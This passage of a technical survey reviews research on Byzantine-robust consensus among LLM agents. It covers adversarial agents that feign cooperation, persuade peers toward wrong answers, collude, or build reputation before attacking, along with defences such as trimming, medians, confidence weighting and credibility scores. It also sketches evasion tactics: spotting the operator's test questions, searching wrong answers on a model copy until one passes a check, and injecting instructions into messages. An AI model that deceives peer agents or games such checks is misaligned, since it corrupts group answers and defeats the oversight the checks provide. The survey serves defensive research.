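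Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. The Byzantine agents were told to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. They could respond strategically to earlier rounds, but had to send everyone the same message. Even one of them made agreement collapse, mostly because runs timed out. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid value, but this is weak evidence that values are hard to corrupt, because the attackers were trying to block agreement, not shift it. The stopping rule also helped the attackers, because a run ended only when two thirds of all agents voted to stop. With four Byzantine agents among twelve, every honest agent had to vote to stop.

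### Solving the question as a private check

A diffusion node tests a neighbour's estimate against its own readings, which no message can change. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to solve the question itself or check the neighbour's reasoning for mistakes. This works well where checking is easier than solving, as when an agent substitutes a proposed root back into an equation. But the agent checks the answer with the same model that may have misunderstood the question. Asking the model again may average out random slips but does not correct a misconception, whereas another reading gives a node new information about the unknown.

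An agent may also switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading other agents' solutions, as happened in the debates studied in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025). The paper reports that promising a fixed payoff for each correct answer didn't significantly reduce these switches, regardless of how many of the other agents agreed with the one that switched. In many cases, the number of switches went up.

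### When honest agents count as bad

An F-local bound is harder to justify for agents than for nodes, because an honest agent that gets a question wrong may send the same message as a lying one. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts weak but honest agents as Byzantine, so the number of Byzantine agents can change from one question to the next.

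On the hardest questions, all the agents may be wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures the share $\beta$ of questions that all 67 models it examines get wrong. No rule that selects one of the models' answers can be right more than $1-\beta$ of the time. The share was above zero for open-ended mathematics and code, and close to zero for multiple-choice questions, perhaps because one of many models will guess the right option. For the same set of science questions, changing only the answer format made the difference: the share was above zero when the models wrote their own answers and close to zero when they chose from a list.

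### Models that make the same mistakes

Averaging and voting both work best when honest errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this holds for nine models from seven model families. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 people served as the truth. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about

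$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges carried about 2.2 votes' worth of information. As with the sensors disturbed by the same gust of wind, adding more has a limit: judges with this correlation could never be worth more than 2.6 independent ones, however many there were.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, and all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item. They were all wrong on 51. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Reweighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when the method had access to the right answers.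 None of these tests included attackers.

Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

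$$p_1p_2+\rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} ,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their individual error rates on false claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.26 raises this to 2.2%. They tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation, and they varied a great deal from pair to pair.

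Gorbett and colleagues also show how to catch some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. For example, a tester can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so no consistency test can detect the error.

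When most honest agents make the same mistake, a rule that follows the majority, such as a median or trimming rule, discards the right answer as an outlier. An attacker could also look for questions on which popular models tend to agree on a wrong answer and add its votes to theirs.

### Influence through argument

In diffusion LMS, a message with zero weight has no direct effect. A language model, however, takes the message as input, so a persuasive argument can change its answer regardless of the weight the designer intended.

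Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, found that a form of weighted averaging nevertheless describes the outcome well. They had agents report a probability for each of five options over ten rounds, and fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists use for human opinions:

$$b_k(t+1) = g\,s_k+(1-g)\Big[h\,b_k(t)+(1-h)\sum_{\ell}w_{\ell k}\,b_\ell(t)\Big] .$$

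Here $b_k$ is agent $k$'s current opinion, $s_k$ is its original opinion, $g$ is its attachment to the original, $h$ is its reluctance to change its current opinion, and $w_{\ell k}$ is the influence of neighbour $\ell$. For six language models on two types of question, the fitted curves explained 85–98% of the variation in the agents' opinions. Curves fitted only to rounds up to the seventh explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three rounds.

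The equation resembles a combine step with a pull towards something private. In diffusion LMS that pull comes from new readings and points towards the truth. Here it points towards the agent's first opinion, right or wrong. Suppose all honest agents start with a belief of 0 in some false answer, and one attacker never moves from 1. If each honest agent gives the attacker an influence of $w$, their belief settles at

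$$b = \frac{c\,w}{g+c\,w}, \qquad c=(1-g)(1-h) .$$

With six fully linked agents and equal influence, $w$ is 0.2. If $h$ is 0.5, the false belief settles at 0.09 when the attachment $g$ is 0.5, and at 0.47 when $g$ is 0.1. When $g$ is zero, it reaches 1 however small $w$ is, because nothing pulls the agents back, as happened to the node captured through distance-based weights. Adding honest agents lowers $w$, which helps as long as $g$ is above zero. With 21 agents and $g$ at 0.1, the false belief would settle at 0.18. Abedini and colleagues reach the same conclusions in their analysis, and warn that very stubborn agents have trouble reaching agreement.

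The agents never compute these equations. A researcher estimates $w$ afterwards from how much each agent influenced the others, so a more persuasive message has a larger $w$. In the experiments, the attacker was given a random wrong answer and told to keep defending it and rebut everyone else. It had a strategic aim, but there was no defence for it to adapt to. Abedini and colleagues measured the percentage of honest agents that switched from a right answer to a wrong one by the end, on questions the group answered correctly without an attacker. In groups of six, the average was 33% when everyone could talk to everyone. In a star-shaped network, it was 65% with the attacker at the centre and 24% with it at the edge.

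Their defence has a central operator occasionally insert questions with known answers and reduce the trust weights of agents that answer them incorrectly. They report that it also works against adaptive attackers. However, it depends on attackers being unable to recognise the test questions, since an agent that recognised them would answer them correctly and lie on the rest.

Two other papers use designs that help separate persuasion from voting. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), one debater argues for a plausible wrong answer under the same length limit as the honest agents, so it can't gain influence by writing more. Its script is fixed, which makes it strategic but not adaptive. *Persuasion from Within* (November 2026) includes insiders in three rounds of discussion but collects final answers only from the honest agents, so any harm the insiders do must come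 from their arguments.

### A median of evaluators' scores

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer a question separately, without debate, and evaluator agents score the answers. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. For each answer, the system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' five-score vectors. It then returns the answer whose median vector has the highest total. The usual guarantees for the geometric median apply because the score vectors are points in a space.

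The workers were small open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, and the evaluators were stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo compared this with two voting systems in which a leader proposes one answer and the rest approve it, which scored 64 and 50. Jo simulated these baselines by assuming that the leader's answer ranked about a third of the way down the list under one system and halfway down under the other. The comparison therefore measures how much better the top-ranked answer is than a middling one, and provides little evidence about resistance to attacks.

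The test of resilience used a single question, ten workers (one of them bad) and eight honest evaluators. The bad worker inserted advertisements and altered numbers at random. Jo then added up to seven bad evaluators that gave this worker full marks and everyone else zero. They colluded, but their scores didn't depend on those of the honest evaluators. The system chose a correct answer with up to six bad evaluators and the bad worker's answer with seven.

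Jo attributes the failure to exceeding the geometric median's tolerance, but eight of the 15 evaluators were still honest, and a minority can't push a geometric median arbitrarily far. A limited shift can still be enough to corrupt a score. Each report pulls on the median with the same force, so seven identical reports of full marks pull with a force of seven. Eight honest reports would outweigh them if they all pulled in the same direction. But honest evaluators who disagree about the five criteria pull in somewhat different directions, and if their combined force falls below seven, the median is exactly full marks.

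The honest evaluators were also not very accurate. With one bad evaluator present, a wrong answer from an honest worker got a combined score of 83.0, higher than two correct answers, which scored 80.4 and 55.6. A robust median can't correct scores that most evaluators get wrong. Jo notes that the bad worker's answers had obvious signs of tampering, and that a more plausible answer could have exploited the disagreement between evaluators.

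### Six bad agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CP-WBFT, a method that weights agents by confidence. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then returns the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, agents state their confidence as a number between 0 and 1. In another, a small classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong estimates confidence from the model's internal activations.

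The test groups each had seven agents, six of them "Byzantine", and answered ten grade-school maths problems and ten questions about whether a request is safe to answer. With the classifier and a fully linked network, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14.3% to 100% on both tasks. With stated confidence, the share rose from 70% to 90% on the maths problems, but only from 25.7% to 30% on the safety questions. In a star-shaped network with a Byzantine agent at the centre, the share fell from 17.1% to 4.3% on the safety questions.

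The six were older or weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo beside an honest GPT-4o-mini, and none was trying to deceive the others. Zheng and colleagues picked questions that would bring out the difference between the weak and strong models. In the maths test with stated confidence, 70% of the agents were right at the start, so even if the strong agent was always right, the six weak ones must have been right about 65% of the time. In the tests with the classifier, the weak agents were wrong at first, but the final 100% includes them. All six gave up their wrong answers when they met a more confident neighbour. A Byzantine agent would have no reason to do this, so the result concerns tolerance of weak models that follow the rules.

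### Confidence computed by the receiver

Lee and colleagues object that an adversary would falsify its stated confidence. An agent that reports a confidence of 1.0 can win every comparison under CP-WBFT. In their alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), the receiving agent solves the question itself, compares its reasoning with each neighbour's answer, and gives that answer a score between 0 and 1. It discards up to $F$ of the answers that score lower than its own, starting with the lowest. It then gives the remaining answers and their scores to its model, which produces a revised answer. This second prompt excludes the discarded answers, so their weight in it is zero.

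The filter is adapted from W-MSR but trims only the low end, since a very high score isn't suspicious the way an extreme value is. Lee and colleagues also require the network to be $(F+1)$-robust. They prove that a retained answer then scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent, and that at least one agent can still reach all the others after the discards.

These guarantees are weaker than they sound because they concern scores and connections, not correctness. A network of seven fully linked agents, three of them Byzantine, is 4-robust and so meets the condition for $F=3$. If the Byzantine answers score well, a reliable agent may discard all three of its reliable neighbours and keep only the Byzantine ones. The agent that can still reach everyone may then also be Byzantine. For W-MSR, LeBlanc and colleagues required the reliable agents to form an $(F+1)$-robust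 network by themselves, which the four reliable agents here are too few to do. The protection in SAC depends mainly on the accuracy of the scoring.

In most of the tests, seven agents exchanged answers for six rounds. Four used a stronger model, two used a weaker one, and one was adversarial. The last row of the table is for a test with four strong agents and three adversaries. The figures are percentages of correct answers before and after the exchange in fully linked networks.

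| Questions | Strong model | Strong agents, CP-WBFT | Strong agents, SAC | Weak agents, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition maths problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81 → 50 | 81 → 78 | 26 → 34 |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85 → 17 | 83 → 82 | 77 → 80 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68 → 47 | 68 → 72 | 42 → 55 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78 → 0 | 74 → 67 | 67 → 72 |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100 → 10 | 100 → 93 | none present |

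SAC clearly outperforms CP-WBFT here, but the attack favored SAC. The adversaries repeated a weak model's answers to unrelated questions and claimed a confidence of 1.0. That false claim targets the rule in CP-WBFT, but SAC ignores it. The adversaries didn't adapt their attack to SAC, so they only sent it wrong answers. Answers to unrelated questions are also about the easiest for a receiver to reject.

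The results are mixed by the standard that cooperation should never leave a member worse off. The weak agents gained in all five tests, while the strong ones lost a little in four. On HMMT-25, the four strong agents were right on every question before any exchange, so a plain vote among all seven agents at that point would have been right every time. A vote after six rounds of SAC, which take 91 model calls per question, was right 93.3% of the time.

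Exchanging text also allows an attack that exchanging numbers doesn't. An agent scores all its neighbours' answers in a single prompt to reduce the number of model calls, so a message containing instructions or a misleading argument could affect the other messages' scores as well as its own. Lee and colleagues did not test this, but they do point out that an overconfident weak agent may give correct answers low scores and stay wrong.

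### Why a majority of bad agents can be tolerable

An honest agent that can recognise a correct answer needs only one correct message, however many wrong ones it receives. The loss-based filter for nodes needed no bound on Byzantine neighbours for the same reason. Claims of tolerance above one half therefore need not conflict with the limits for medians and for the Byzantine generals, which apply when a member has no information beyond the messages.

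The reliability of the check replaces the limit on the number of bad agents. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of judging each answer correctly, independently of the others. If it receives one right answer and six different wrong ones, it has a 93% chance of judging all seven correctly. At 90% reliability, that chance falls to 48%. An adversary with a copy of the same model can greatly improve its odds by testing wrong answers on the copy before sending one. If each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of passing, 20 attempts give the adversary an 88% chance of finding one that passes. Several bad agents could then all send that answer. Tests in which the bad agents are merely wrong don't include this kind of search.

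### Credibility from past answers

A group can also learn whom to trust. Ebrahimi and colleagues start every agent with a credibility of 0.5 and update it after each question by

$$c \leftarrow c\,(1+\eta\times\text{contribution}\times r) ,$$

where $r$ is between −1 and 1 and rates the group's final answer, the contribution is the agent's share in producing that answer, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. This is close to multiplicative weights. In groups that talk, however, no formula can separate one agent's effect from another's, so a judge model reads the whole conversation and estimates the contributions.

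In the main tests, three of the five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. All five used the same small model, and the stronger GPT-4o mini was the judge. With agents based on Qwen2.5, giving the coordinator credibility scores raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 65% to 75.5%. On mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy stayed near 31% with one to four adversaries, while simpler strategies never exceeded 24%. But a plain majority vote did better on the grade-school problems, partly because the judge misjudged contributions to longer calculations. Honest agents also sometimes persuaded the adversaries to give the right answer. The adversaries never saw their scores and did not adapt to the rule, so they were strategic only in a limited sense.

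The method can handle a majority of bad agents only because it relies on a trusted judge outside the group. When a small Llama model replaced that judge, accuracy on the grade-school problems dropped by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge the obvious question of why not give the task directly to the stronger judge.

An agent can build a good record and then start giving bad answers, and some recent work doesn't test for this. *DART* (2026), a reputation system that keeps its records on a blockchain, was tested against three adversaries that corrupted 100%, 70% and 60% of their output. The paper concedes that an attacker who knew how the system updates reputations could mix good and bad work to stay just above the cut-off.

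MiniRep, from September 2026, is a more demanding test. Three of its ten agents were malicious and used seven attacks. In some, they built up a reputation before attacking on every later task, or only some of them attacked. In others they colluded, either by giving different arguments for the same false conclusion or by searching for the wrong answer with the largest estimated effect on the result. MiniRep combines each agent's record with a small verifier model's check of its current answer. It also caps the combined influence of agents that run on the same underlying model, which requires a reliable register of which model each agent uses. The cap doesn't cover errors that different models share.

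On competition mathematics, MiniRep answered correctly 61.95% of the time under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best of seven alternatives, which included majority voting and established reputation systems. It beat all seven in 84 of 112 attack conditions. Without an attack, the scores were 66.75% and 59.25%. Its lead was about 7.5 percentage points in both cases, so most of the advantage seems to come from choosing better answers in general. On programming problems under the two attacks that build trust first, MiniRep beat the best alternative by one to three problems out of 100 in five of eight conditions and tied in two. Zhang and colleagues replayed stored answers and left out the debate rounds, so the malicious agents could influence the vote but could not change honest agents' answers.
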